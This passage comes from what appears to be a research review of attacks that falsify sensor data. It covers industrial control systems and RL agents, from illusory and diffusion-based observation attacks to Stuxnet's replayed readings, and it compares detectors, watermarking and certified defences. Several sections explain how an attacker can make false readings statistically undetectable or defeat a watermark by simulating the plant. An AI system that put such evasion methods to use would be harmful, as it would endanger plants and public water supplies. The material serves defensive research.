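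$$\min_{\tau}\;\max_{s}\; D_s(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad FA(\tau) \le FA(\bar{\tau}) + \gamma$$

Here $\tau$ is the list of thresholds, $D_s$ is the hidden error the attacker can cause in critical sensor $s$, and $FA$ is the number of false alarms. $FA$ can exceed the number under the original thresholds $\bar{\tau}$ by at most $\gamma$.

Finding the exact attack that does the most damage is computationally hard, so the researchers improve the thresholds step by step. At each step, they work out the most damaging hidden attack, lower the threshold of the sensor it affects most, and raise the threshold of the sensor it affects least. For example, two detectors that each raise 12 false alarms a day might end up raising 18 and 6. The operator still gets 24, but more now come from the sensor where a hidden attack would do the most damage.

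In the reactor, this meant starting with a stricter test on the liquid level in one vessel and a looser one on the reactor's temperature. The final thresholds greatly reduced the largest hidden error without adding false alarms. The researchers adjusted thresholds only for linear predictors. Before any adjustment, neural networks predicted sensor readings more accurately but often allowed larger hidden errors. The model that fits normal data best may therefore be a poor choice for security.

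The game measures harm by the size of the error in the reading, not by its effect on the plant. A small error in pressure can matter more than a large one in product level, so an operator would need to weight each sensor by the damage its errors could cause.

### What later studies add

In studies from 2025 and 2026, the attacker has more options. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) simulates a conventional controller that adds fluoride to drinking water. The simulation uses a model fitted to data from a plant in Malaysia. The attacker changes the dose, predicts the effect, and subtracts that prediction from the reported fluoride level. If the attacker's model is wrong by 5%, about 5% of the change remains in the reported level. Raising the fluoride by 20% would then change the reported level by only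 about 1%, which noise can hide.

Across 10,201 simulations, PASAD detected these attacks more consistently than CUSUM, although CUSUM was more sensitive in some cases where the attacker's model was nearly right. PASAD did badly against flat lines and noise in 2020, so its ranking depends on the attack. Mattos and colleagues set both thresholds just above the highest score in attack-free runs and reported no false alarms. But their simulations reused the same noise sequence, so a real plant would probably have some.

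An attacker may be able to cause harm without falsifying any values. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) used RL to train an attacker that delays messages inside a control system to wear out equipment and gradually spoil the product. The study is mainly about water treatment, and the researchers tested the attack on a rig that mixes liquids under industrial controls. A cautious version of the attack made the process miss its targets by about 3%. A more aggressive one caused a 9% error but was easier to detect.

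The cautious attacker reduced the detection rates of five neural-network detectors by 17% to 28% with no information about them, and by up to 99.95% with full information. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors based on physical rules. They used the trained attacker to produce examples for training better detectors. This is useful, but it may run into the problem that Jia and colleagues found with unfamiliar attacks.

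*PIA* (2026) uses a language model to design a detector from a description of the plant. The model produces a short list of physical relations that an engineer can review, and the detector then runs without the model. Several relations cover each component, so an attacker would have to forge readings well beyond the part of the plant under attack. In principle, this makes it much harder to conceal an attack by forging four sensors' readings.

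### What a fair test requires

A detector can miss every attack and still have high accuracy. In Erba and Tippenhauer's test of the detector that predicts pressure, the detector missed every attack reading after the constant signal was introduced, but its accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%. Most readings in the data are normal, so even a detector that never raises an alarm scores well. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data sets for industrial control systems, finds that researchers still report accuracy and rarely report detection delays or false alarms per unit of time. Some also choose the alarm threshold after seeing the test data, which makes the detector look better than it would be in use.

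A test should therefore fix the false-alarm rate in advance and state it in terms an operator can use. At a rate of 1%, a detector wrongly flags about one reading a day on BATADAL, which has a reading every 15 minutes, but 864 a day on WADI, which has one every second.

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared 11 detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On a simulated chemical process, the classical methods detected six of seven disturbances perfectly. They did less well on data from a real sodium-cooling facility, where detection fell unevenly and the neural networks did worst. Simulator results alone are therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform in a working plant.

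Researchers also need to say what counts as a detection. Some count an entire attack as detected after a single alarm. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) avoids this by scoring each reading separately at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Sherlock* (2025), which presents a power-grid data set, recommends reporting the number of attacks detected, the number of false alarms and the average time to detection. Detection time matters because, as *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) points out, many detectors raise the alarm only after an attack has significantly affected the plant.

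Tests should use an attacker who knows the detector and responds to it, because every detector in this section that faced such an attacker did much worse than it did on recorded attacks. Tests should also measure what happens to the water. *Closing the Applied Cybersecurity Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) finds that research on water systems mostly evaluates whether a method detects or classifies an attack, not the physical damage that follows. Jia and colleagues did not test whether their hidden attacks could damage the plant, and Mattos and colleagues left the link to health limits for future work.

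Real attacks on water systems have so far been cruder than the ones in these studies. At a Norwegian dam in 2025, attackers tried to enter a setting of 999%, which a range check would reject. Mattos and colleagues found 30 publicly reported incidents at water facilities over 11 years, none of which contaminated the supply, largely because operators switched to manual control. A useful measure of damage would be how far an attack can move the fluoride or tank level before an alarm sounds, and whether operators would still have time to take over.

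## Simulated RL agents: attacks no statistical test can see

A detector with a perfect model of a plant's normal behaviour would have caught the flat lines and noise that got past most of Erba and Tippenhauer's detectors. But it would still miss false readings that occurred exactly as often, and in the same order, as true ones. Researchers have worked out this limiting case for simulated RL agents ("agent" is the usual RL term for a learned controller).

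### Small budgets and wide ranges

False observations are among the most studied attacks on RL, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Much of the research uses a model from Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each time step $t$ the system has a true state $s_t$, and the attacker shows the agent a report $o_t$ instead:

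$$o_t = s_t + \delta_t, \qquad a_t \sim \pi(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(s_t, a_t), \qquad \lVert \delta_t \rVert \le B$$

The policy $\pi$ picks the action $a_t$ from the report, but the next true state depends on the current true state and the action, through the system's dynamics $P$. The attacker never changes the true state directly, so all the harm comes from the agent's own actions. The attacker aims to minimize the agent's return, which is its total reward over a run. $B$ is the perturbation budget.

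A budget limits how far a false reading can be from the true state, while an admissible range is fixed regardless of that state. When the room whose controller accepts 10 to 35 °C is at 22 °C, a budget of 0.5 °C lets the attacker report only values from 21.5 to 22.5 °C. The range check alone allows anything from 10 to 35 °C. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the budget prevents the attacker from replacing an observation arbitrarily and allows only changes that resemble sensor errors. Experiments with small budgets are therefore good evidence about noisy sensors, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who can write any valid value.

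The practice of using small budgets comes from image recognition, where an altered picture has to look unchanged to a person. That reason applies poorly to thermometer readings, since 19 °C looks as ordinary as 22 °C.

### When false data are as likely as true data

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, asked what the best possible detector could achieve if it recorded everything the agent observed and did. Let $P(x)$ now be the probability of a particular record $x$ without an attack, and $Q(x)$ its probability with one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

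$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For each record from normal operation, the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the record is without the attack than with it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over those records. It is zero only if every record is equally likely in both cases.

Suppose a test has a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and misses a share $\beta$ of attacks. Whatever calculation the test uses, it must satisfy

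$$\alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The left side is zero only when $\alpha = 1-\beta$. So if the divergence is zero, the alarm sounds as often with an attack as without one. A test with 3% false alarms then catches 3% of attacks, the same as raising an alarm at random 3% of the time.

Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack "illusory" if the divergence is at most a chosen limit $\varepsilon$, and "perfect" if the divergence is zero. A small but nonzero divergence eventually makes the attack detectable, because divergences from independent runs add up. Catching 90% of attacks at a 3% false-alarm rate requires a total divergence of at least 2.1 (using natural logarithms). At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ per run, the defender needs more than 200 runs, so an attack that wrecks a machine on every run could wreck more than 200 machines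 before the defender can detect it this reliably.

*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to conventional controllers. It uses a likelihood-based measure of stealth to design attacks on linear control systems, including attacks that adapt while under way.

### Two starting states and the price of hiding

Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step task to illustrate what an attacker gives up by hiding. The system starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The agent reads a report of the state, picks one of two actions and receives a reward. With accurate reports, its average reward is 1.

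An attacker who doesn't care about detection misreports the state every time, and the return falls to 0. But the reported state is then A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. The divergence is about 0.23, so a test with a 3% false-alarm rate would need at least ten runs to catch 90% of such attacks.

The undetectable attacker misreports A every time and B half the time:

| True state | Reported as A | Reported as B | Total |
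|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All runs | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The bottom row is the same as it would be with true reports, so the divergence is zero. The agent's return is now 1/6, because it still receives a true report in one run out of three.

Those three returns fit a payoff of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B, and nothing for a wrong one. With honest reports, the agent then earns $\tfrac13 \cdot 2 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12 = 1$, and under the undetectable attack it earns $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac16$.

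To stay hidden, the attacker must balance each false "A" with a false "B", which limits how often it can lie. State B occurs twice as often as A, so even an attacker who lies about every A can lie about only half the Bs.

With these payoffs, an agent that ignored the reports and always took the action suited to A would earn 2/3. That is less than it would earn by trusting accurate reports, but four times what it would earn by trusting the false ones. A controller that ignores its sensors can therefore be a sensible fallback here, unlike the fixed-time plan in Cologne.

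The agent's payoffs fall from 1 to 1/6 on average, which would also reveal a problem if the agent could observe them. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that it has no such independent signal while operating. The assumption is reasonable for a frozen policy like the one in Cologne, but an operator can often check results another way.

### Four control tasks and ten observers

In a longer task, each report must also follow from the one before. In the perfect attack, the attacker misreports the starting state and then reports a simulation of what the agent's actual actions would have done from that false start. The agent controls the simulation, while the real machine responds to actions meant for a different situation. All four tasks in the study have starting states that are symmetric about a point, so the mirror image of the true start is as likely as the true one.

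Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a second attacker by RL to do as much harm as possible within a limit on detectability. The attacker is penalised when its reports stray from what the dynamics predict, and the penalty grows whenever the attack exceeds the limit. Calculating the divergence exactly over a long run is very hard, because each step depends on the whole history. In a master's thesis, *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Jain (2024) extended the exact calculation only to two time steps. For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues approximated the divergence by the average squared gap between each report and the value predicted from the previous report, which is in effect a residual.

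In the version Franzmeyer and colleagues published in 2024, the agents had to swing up a pendulum (Pendulum), balance a pole on a cart (CartPole), and move a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and a one-legged hopper (Hopper). The detector had learned the dynamics from normal runs and scored how unusual each step was. A CUSUM test on these scores gave false alarms in about 3% of runs. The researchers scaled every measurement by its largest normal size. The older attack, trained by RL only to cause harm, and the constrained attack each had a budget of 0.2 for all the measurements together. The perfect attack had a budget of 1.

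| Task | Return, no attack | Older attack: return (runs flagged) | Constrained attack: return (runs flagged) | Perfect attack: return (runs flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

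The detector flagged the perfect attack about as often as it flagged normal runs, as the theory predicts. The constrained attack was nearly as hard to detect and usually did more harm, because its training rewarded harm, whereas the perfect attack mirrors the starting state. The perfect attack had little effect in Hopper, and Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the hopper moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes.

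Detection rates for the constrained attack were low partly because the researchers tuned its limit to this detector's sensitivity, so a different detector might do better. In HalfCheetah the constrained attack triggered no alarms, while 3.1% of normal runs did, so its reports were in a sense too normal. A test that also flagged unusually low anomaly scores might detect this over many runs.

A detector may catch the older attack too late to stop it. CartPole gives one point for each step the pole stays up, so a return of 9 means the pole fell after about nine steps. When the researchers adjusted their harm figures for detection, they counted every flagged run as harmless, which assumes that the alarm always comes early enough to help.

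Even with a small budget of 0.05, the constrained attack cut the CartPole return from 500 to 13, and the detector flagged 1.5% of runs.

The researchers also showed short videos of Pendulum and CartPole to ten graduate students who knew nothing about the attacks. After watching a normal example, the students said whether each video showed the same system. They marked 34% of normal videos as different, compared with 32% under the constrained attack and 81% under the older attack. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference between normal videos and the constrained attack, and the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames. An experienced operator watching a familiar machine for an hour might do better.

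#### What the attacker must know

The attacker in these experiments knows the system's dynamics, sees the true state, can practise against the agent's policy and controls every observation. All the results come from simulation. A real machine seldom starts in a random, symmetric state, and an operator who knows how it started could spot a false starting state. A single measurement that the attacker can't alter might also reveal that the observation history is false.

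An attacker needs time to learn a system's dynamics, and a defender can use that time. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent that has no model of its system and instead looks for shifts in its own estimates of future reward. The study compares how long the attacker must learn to stay hidden with how long the agent must learn to detect the attack. It proves that the agent's learning time grows at the same rate as a model-based detector's, and it also covers intermittent attacks. This is encouraging for policies like the one in Cologne, although a result about growth rates does not guarantee that the agent finishes learning before the attacker does.

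Eghtesad and colleagues trained a detector against an adaptive attacker. The detector receives the same falsified travel times as the vehicles, so an attacker who made those times exactly as likely as true ones would evade it, no matter how long the training lasted.

### Removing a pedestrian from the picture

The room and the four control tasks have between one and a few dozen measurements, while a camera image has thousands. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that small budgets are especially misleading for images. In a driving simulator, they let an attacker change the brightness of each pixel by up to 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. The altered picture was visibly noisy but still showed the pedestrians standing at the crossing.

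Their own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model trained on normal footage to generate realistic false frames that change the meaning of the scene while keeping every pixel's brightness valid. It has two versions, both of which make the car drive on. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and alters the details that matter to the agent, for example by removing the pedestrian. SHIFT-I continues from the frames the agent has already received and gradually creates a false journey in which the car has already passed the crossing.

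Existing defences worked well against noise. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, an undefended agent scores 34.1 without an attack. An agent with one of the best defences scored between 28.5 and 29.4 under noise attacks at the 15-level budget, but only 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. SHIFT's false frames also looked more normal than the noisy ones. An autoencoder trained on clean frames had an average error of about 1.0 on SHIFT's frames, compared with 4.4 to 6.1 on the noisy ones.

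Another defence, DMBP, uses a diffusion model and recent observations to estimate the true frame, much as MDRC reconstructs traffic data. Its results depended on how the attack worked:

| Task | No attack or defence | SHIFT-O on every step | SHIFT-O on a quarter of steps | SHIFT-I on every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −14.0 | −9.8 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −184.8 | 65.4 | −302.0 |
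| Driving simulator | 40.3 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 6.2 |

These are averages over ten runs, and some vary widely. Sun and colleagues conclude that SHIFT breaks all known defences, which fits the columns for constant attacks. But when SHIFT-O altered only a quarter of the frames, DMBP preserved most of the agent's score in Freeway and Doom.

DMBP removes whatever looks abnormal, so it leaves a realistic empty crossing in place. SHIFT therefore gives some experimental support to the earlier concern that MDRC might fail against a steady, realistic false queue.

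Sun and colleagues found that no attack did best on all three of their aims: changing the meaning of the scene, fitting what the agent has already seen, and staying close to the truth. SHIFT-I shows the agent an imagined sequence that drifts so far from reality that one true frame would expose it. SHIFT-O stays closer to the truth, but a detector that tracks objects could notice a pedestrian vanishing between frames. The attacker in these tests also had the true frames in real time and full knowledge of the agent and its defences.

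### Training an agent to withstand false reports

To make a policy less sensitive to falsified observations, Zhang and colleagues penalised it during training for acting very differently on similar observations. This made agents considerably more robust to strong attacks, and in several tasks it improved their performance even without an attacker. They also found that training on falsified observations, which works for image classifiers, was ineffective for many RL tasks.

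*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) goes further by using RL to train an attacker alongside the agent, a method known as ATLA. The agent then trains against an attacker that learns to find its particular weaknesses.

Randomised smoothing is simpler. The agent adds random noise to each observation before acting on it, so the noise masks a small deliberate change.

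Franzmeyer and colleagues tested smoothing and ATLA against the older attacks. At a budget of 0.05, smoothing improved the agents' performance under attack by an average of 61%, and ATLA by 10%. At 0.2, the gains were only 15% and 8%. Individual results varied. On a scale of harm from 0 to 100, smoothing cut the RL-trained attack's score from 85 to 50 at the smaller budget and from 87 to 72 at the larger one. Against a different attack on CartPole, the score stayed at 97 at the larger budget, even with smoothing.

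Better training would probably help only up to a point. Suppose an attacker can make the thermometer read 22 °C whether the room is at 19 °C or 25 °C. The room needs heat in the first case but not the second, yet the policy receives the same reading in both, so training can't make it act correctly each time. It can learn to compromise or to rely less on the thermometer. A smooth policy helps when nearby states need similar actions, but states across a whole admissible range often need different ones.

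*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) proves a related limit for attacks that scramble the states an agent observes during training. The limit is a lower bound on the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. The proof assumes that the agent builds a model of its environment and uses that model to plan.

### What a certificate covers

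Tests against known attacks can't show what a better attacker would do. Certified robustness provides a guarantee instead, such as a minimum average return against every attack within a stated budget. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several methods. CARRL calculates each action's worst-case value over all states close to the reported one, and picks the action with the highest. CROP can certify a single decision by calculating how far the reported state could move before the agent's preferred action changed.

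Several methods build on randomised smoothing. If the agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a small change by the attacker shifts the distribution of noisy observations only slightly, and most of the new distribution overlaps the old one. For a change of size $\varepsilon$, the probability of any event can differ by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

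where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a rough illustration, suppose a smoothed CartPole agent averages the maximum return of 500 when $\sigma = 0.2$, the noise level that Li, Panda and Xiang used for that task. Its average return can then fall by at most this fraction of 500:

| Attacker's budget for the whole run | Largest change in any probability | Guaranteed average return |
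|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 401 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 309 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 106 |
| 1.0 | 99% | 6 |

The budget here covers the whole run, whereas Franzmeyer and colleagues allowed a fresh budget at every step. Li, Panda and Xiang limit the total,

$$\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \delta_t \rVert_p^{\,p}\right)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

With $p = 2$, a constant offset of 0.2 held for 500 steps uses a budget of $0.2 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 4.5$. The largest budgets in the experiments were about 1. Such a certificate therefore gives little protection against a persistent offset, like the one in the heated room or the false queue in Cologne. The calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget on the first observation, a simplification from earlier work.

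The certified return never rose as the budget grew, but training could raise the whole curve. Li, Panda and Xiang trained agents to avoid variable returns as well as low ones, by maximising

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[R]$$

where $R$ is the return and $\beta$, now a negative number, sets how much the agent dislikes variation. In a simulated Moon landing, the guarantee improved as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8, where the policy became too cautious. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) takes a more direct route and trains the policy to enlarge the neighbourhood that its certificate covers.

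More noise also widens the guarantee but makes control worse. In the room example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C gives almost no guarantee against a single report that is 3 °C too low, since probabilities could change by up to 99.7%. Limiting that change to 20% requires a standard deviation of about 6 °C, which is too much noise for the controller to keep the room near 22 °C.

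## Replayed recordings: testing sensors by disturbing the system

The best-hidden attacks on simulated agents needed a model of the system, but an attacker without a model can hide an attack by replaying a recording of normal operation. Stuxnet, malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used recordings this way.

### Twenty-one seconds of normal readings

The plant enriched uranium in thousands of fragile centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how one version of Stuxnet infected the industrial controllers of the system that protected them. The malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and played them in a loop to the operators' screens and automatic alarms while it closed valves and let gas pressure build up. The plant's own control program, a conventional one with no learned policy, kept running on the recorded readings, but its commands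 no longer had any effect.

*Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, reports that this version of the malware was in circulation by November 2007. Before recording, it waited for the plant to settle into a steady state, which could take about 30 days. A recording of a steady state looks normal whenever someone plays it back.

How much damage this did is unclear. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) gives Stuxnet as a possible cause. By then the attackers had introduced a second method, which changed the rotors' speed. Langner found that this method only suspended the control program, though many accounts say that it replayed recordings like the first. Any display would have kept showing the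 last speed, which looked right because the speed is normally constant. He adds that staff without ear protection could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again.

### Why a recording passes the tests

Every value in a recording came from a real sensor, so range checks and outlier tests accept it. A rate-of-change check can catch only the joins where the recording starts or repeats. A search for repeated sequences would probably find a 21-second loop, because the loop repeats its noise exactly, which a working sensor almost never does. An attacker can avoid this by using a longer recording.

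A residual test often fails as well. Take a hypothetical tank whose level $x_k$, in centimetres from its target, follows

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = x_k + v_k$$

where $u_k$ is the controller's adjustment, $y_k$ the reading, and $w_k$ and $v_k$ are random disturbances with variances of 0.5 and 1. The controller estimates the level by averaging its prediction and the reading, then corrects half the estimated error. (These are the best settings if the aim is to keep the average of $x^2/2 + u^2$ low.)

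Suppose that when a replay begins, the controller's prediction differs by 1 cm from the one it made at that point in the recording. At each step, averaging halves the gap and the correction halves it again, leaving 0.25 cm after one step and less than 0.001 cm after five. From then on, the controller repeats its recorded commands and the residuals match those in the recording, even if the real tank is empty.

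Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey, give the general condition. At each step the gap is multiplied by

$$\mathcal{A} = (A + BL)(I - KC)$$

where $A$ and $B$ describe how the state changes by itself and in response to commands, $L$ turns the estimated state into a command, $C$ turns the state into readings, and $K$ is the weight on each new reading. If the gap shrinks over time, the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate. If it grows, the detection rate rises to 100%.

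In the room with the false thermometer, the controller's extra heat left a lasting residual. A replay leaves none because the controller behaves normally, but this also means the attacker needs another way to do harm, such as Stuxnet's valve commands. Replaying only some of the sensors may fail. Teixeira and colleagues explain that the attacker may then need to know enough about the plant to confine the visible damage to those sensors.

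A frozen learned policy can be an even easier target than the tank's controller, which needs a few steps to settle. If the policy always picks the same action for the same reports, a full replay makes it repeat the recorded actions immediately.

### A secret signal in the commands

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence now known as physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random number to each command:

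$$u_k = u_k^* + \Delta u_k, \qquad \Delta u_k \sim N(0, q)$$

Here $u_k^*$ is the command the controller would normally give, and $q$ is the variance of the watermark. If $\Delta u_k$ is 0.4 cm, the real level ends up 0.4 cm higher than it otherwise would. The prediction includes the same 0.4 cm, so the residual does not change. A recording contains the plant's response to old random numbers, which do not match the new ones.

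The detector squares each residual and divides by its normal variance $P$, so the average score is 1 in normal operation. For a system with one state, like the tank, the average under replay is

$$1 + \frac{2}{P}\cdot\frac{q}{1-\mathcal{A}^2}$$

The 2 is there because the old and new watermarks both add to the mismatch. In the tank, $P = 2$ and $\mathcal{A} = 0.25$. The watermark also makes control worse. It adds $2q$ to a control cost of 0.75, which gives these figures:

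| Watermark variance $q$ | Extra control cost | Average score under replay | Readings needed, using the size of the residuals | Readings needed, comparing residuals with the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 0.0375 | 10% | 1.04 | about 17,000 | about 710 |
| 0.15 | 40% | 1.16 | about 1,100 | about 190 |
| 0.375 | 100% | 1.40 | about 210 | about 83 |

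The last two columns are approximate and assume a test that catches 90% of replays with a 1% false-alarm rate. The final column shows how much the defender gains by using the secret numbers themselves. Each residual is normally unrelated to the latest watermark, but during a replay it tends to have the opposite sign. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) uses both signals in a CUSUM test, with the watermark chosen to give what should be the fastest detection for a fixed increase in control cost.

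Watermarks that add 40% to the control cost are not unusual in this research. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) uses that figure in its example. It also finds that without a watermark, the evidence of a replay declines to zero. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermarking to nonlinear plants and derives a limit on how far the watermark can push the plant off course.

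Most watermarking schemes require an accurate model of the plant, which many learned controllers lack. Liu, Mo and Johansson describe a scheme that learns the parameters it needs while the system runs. In a simulation where the watermark could worsen control performance by at most 10%, the scheme learned for 10,000 steps, after which a replay of 100 readings clearly raised the detection score. The method assumes that the plant is stable without a controller and that nobody attacks it during learning.

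### What a watermark misses

A watermark does not expose a constant offset added to live readings, because it tests only whether a reading responds to the controller. If someone makes the tank's sensor read 3 cm low and the watermark raises the real level by 0.4 cm, the reported level also rises by 0.4 cm. A watermark would also miss the room's false thermometer and the 20 invented cars at the Cologne junction, as long as the real queue is free to change.

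It also fails against an attacker who sees the commands and can simulate the response. For the tank, this attacker would report the level from a simulation,

$$\tilde{x}_{k+1} = \tilde{x}_k + u_k + \tilde{w}_k, \qquad \tilde{y}_k = \tilde{x}_k + \tilde{v}_k$$

where $\tilde{w}_k$ and $\tilde{v}_k$ are invented noise with the usual variances. The command $u_k$ already includes the watermark, so the false readings respond to it correctly. Rani (2023), in *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection of Man-In-The-Middle-Attacks*, notes that an attacker with a perfect model would be undetectable if they could also observe the control actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues' perfect attack worked this way.

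Stuxnet's fixed loop of recorded readings would not have responded to a watermark, so a check could have exposed it, as long as the check ran outside the infected controller. But the malware sat between the control program and the plant and could read every command. A version that also simulated the plant well could have passed the check.

Liu, Mo and Johansson describe an alternative, multiplicative watermarking, that does not disturb the plant. A filter scrambles each reading at the sensor, and a matching filter restores it at the controller. The filters' settings change over time, so an old recording no longer decodes correctly. While the two filters are synchronised, control is as good as without them. The method requires some computing power at the sensor and a secret shared by the sensor and controller. It would not catch an attacker who replaces the reading before it reaches the first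 filter.

### An attacker who first learns the system

*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Rani and Franceschetti, replaces the strong assumption of perfect knowledge with a learning phase. The attacker watches the system without interfering and estimates how likely each next state is after each action. They then take over the plant and send the RL agent simulated states that respond to its actions. A secret watermark would not help, so detection depends on errors in the attacker's simulation.

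The agent has no model to compare the reports with, but it has learned a value $\hat Q(x,u)$, the future reward it expects after taking action $u$ in state $x$. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. After each step, the detector calculates

$$d = \hat Q(x,u) - r - \gamma \hat V(x')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $x'$ the next reported state and $\hat V(x')$ the agent's highest value for any action there. This is a residual measured in reward. The detector averages $d$ separately for each combination of state and action, ignores combinations with too few visits, and raises an alarm if any average is larger in size than $(1+\gamma)\bar\varepsilon$. Here $\bar\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the error in the agent's values.

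Let $\Phi$ be the smallest change that the attacker's modelling errors make to expected reward plus discounted future value, across all combinations of state and action. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the test can guarantee detection without false alarms, with a probability approaching 100% over a long attack, only if

$$\nu\,\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\bar\varepsilon$$

where $\nu$ is the share of time the attacker is active. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\bar\varepsilon = 0.1$, the alarm threshold is 0.14 and a constant attack must have $\Phi$ above 0.28. For an attacker who is active a quarter of the time, $\Phi$ must be above 1.12.

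The attacker's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t_b}$ after $t_b$ observations, and the agent's in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t_a}$ after $t_a$. To stay ahead, the agent therefore needs a learning time that grows only in proportion to the attacker's:

$$t_a \propto t_b\,\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

No detector can improve on this linear growth, but the multiplier matters in practice. The fraction is about 9 when $\gamma = 0.4$, the value in the study's simulation, and about 3,600 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so an agent that plans far ahead may need much more experience than the attacker.

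The simulation had 11 positions in a row. An agent tried to stay near the middle, where the reward was highest, but random slips could move it one or two positions off course. The agent detected the attack when it had 5,000 training samples and the attacker had 1,000. The simulation was run 1,000 times for each combination of the agent's and attacker's learning times. As the theory predicts, a roughly straight line separated the combinations where detection usually worked from those where it usually failed.

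The guarantee also requires the agent to visit each relevant combination many times during the attack, and it does not limit how long the alarm can take, so the real machine may fail first. The proof does not cover continuous measurements or neural networks, which Rani and Franceschetti leave for future work. A frozen policy has a further disadvantage, because an eavesdropper can keep learning after the agent has stopped. If each of the Cologne policy's 100,000 training steps was one ten-second decision, the policy learned from about 12 days of traffic, while an attacker could listen for months.

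The agent might expose the attacker's simulation by occasionally taking an unusual action, though the study's own simulation did not test this. An attacker who only watches learns little about actions the agent rarely takes. In the study, the attacker's model treats every next state as equally likely after an action the attacker has never observed. Taking unusual actions would somewhat reduce performance, and the agent would need to have learned their value while the attacker was not watching.

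### Pushing a cart to find the false sensor

Andersson and Dán instead choose disturbances to find out which sensor is giving false measurements. In their simulation, a conventional controller balances a pole on a cart. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and speed, a camera measures its position and the pole's angle, and a motion sensor measures acceleration and turning rate. Their method uses a detector's alarms to estimate the probability that each sensor is under attack. When that probability is uncertain, the method can also apply a force that makes it clearer whether the sensor is under attack.

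To test the encoder, for instance, it calculates one estimate of the state using all the sensors, $\hat x_0$, and another without the encoder, $\hat x_1$. It then looks for the force $u$ that makes the next readings predicted from the two estimates as different as possible. If $f(x)$ is where the system would go with no force and $g(x)$ is the effect of a unit of force, the difference between the predictions is

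$$C\bigl[f(\hat x_0) - f(\hat x_1)\bigr] + C\bigl[g(\hat x_0) - g(\hat x_1)\bigr]u$$

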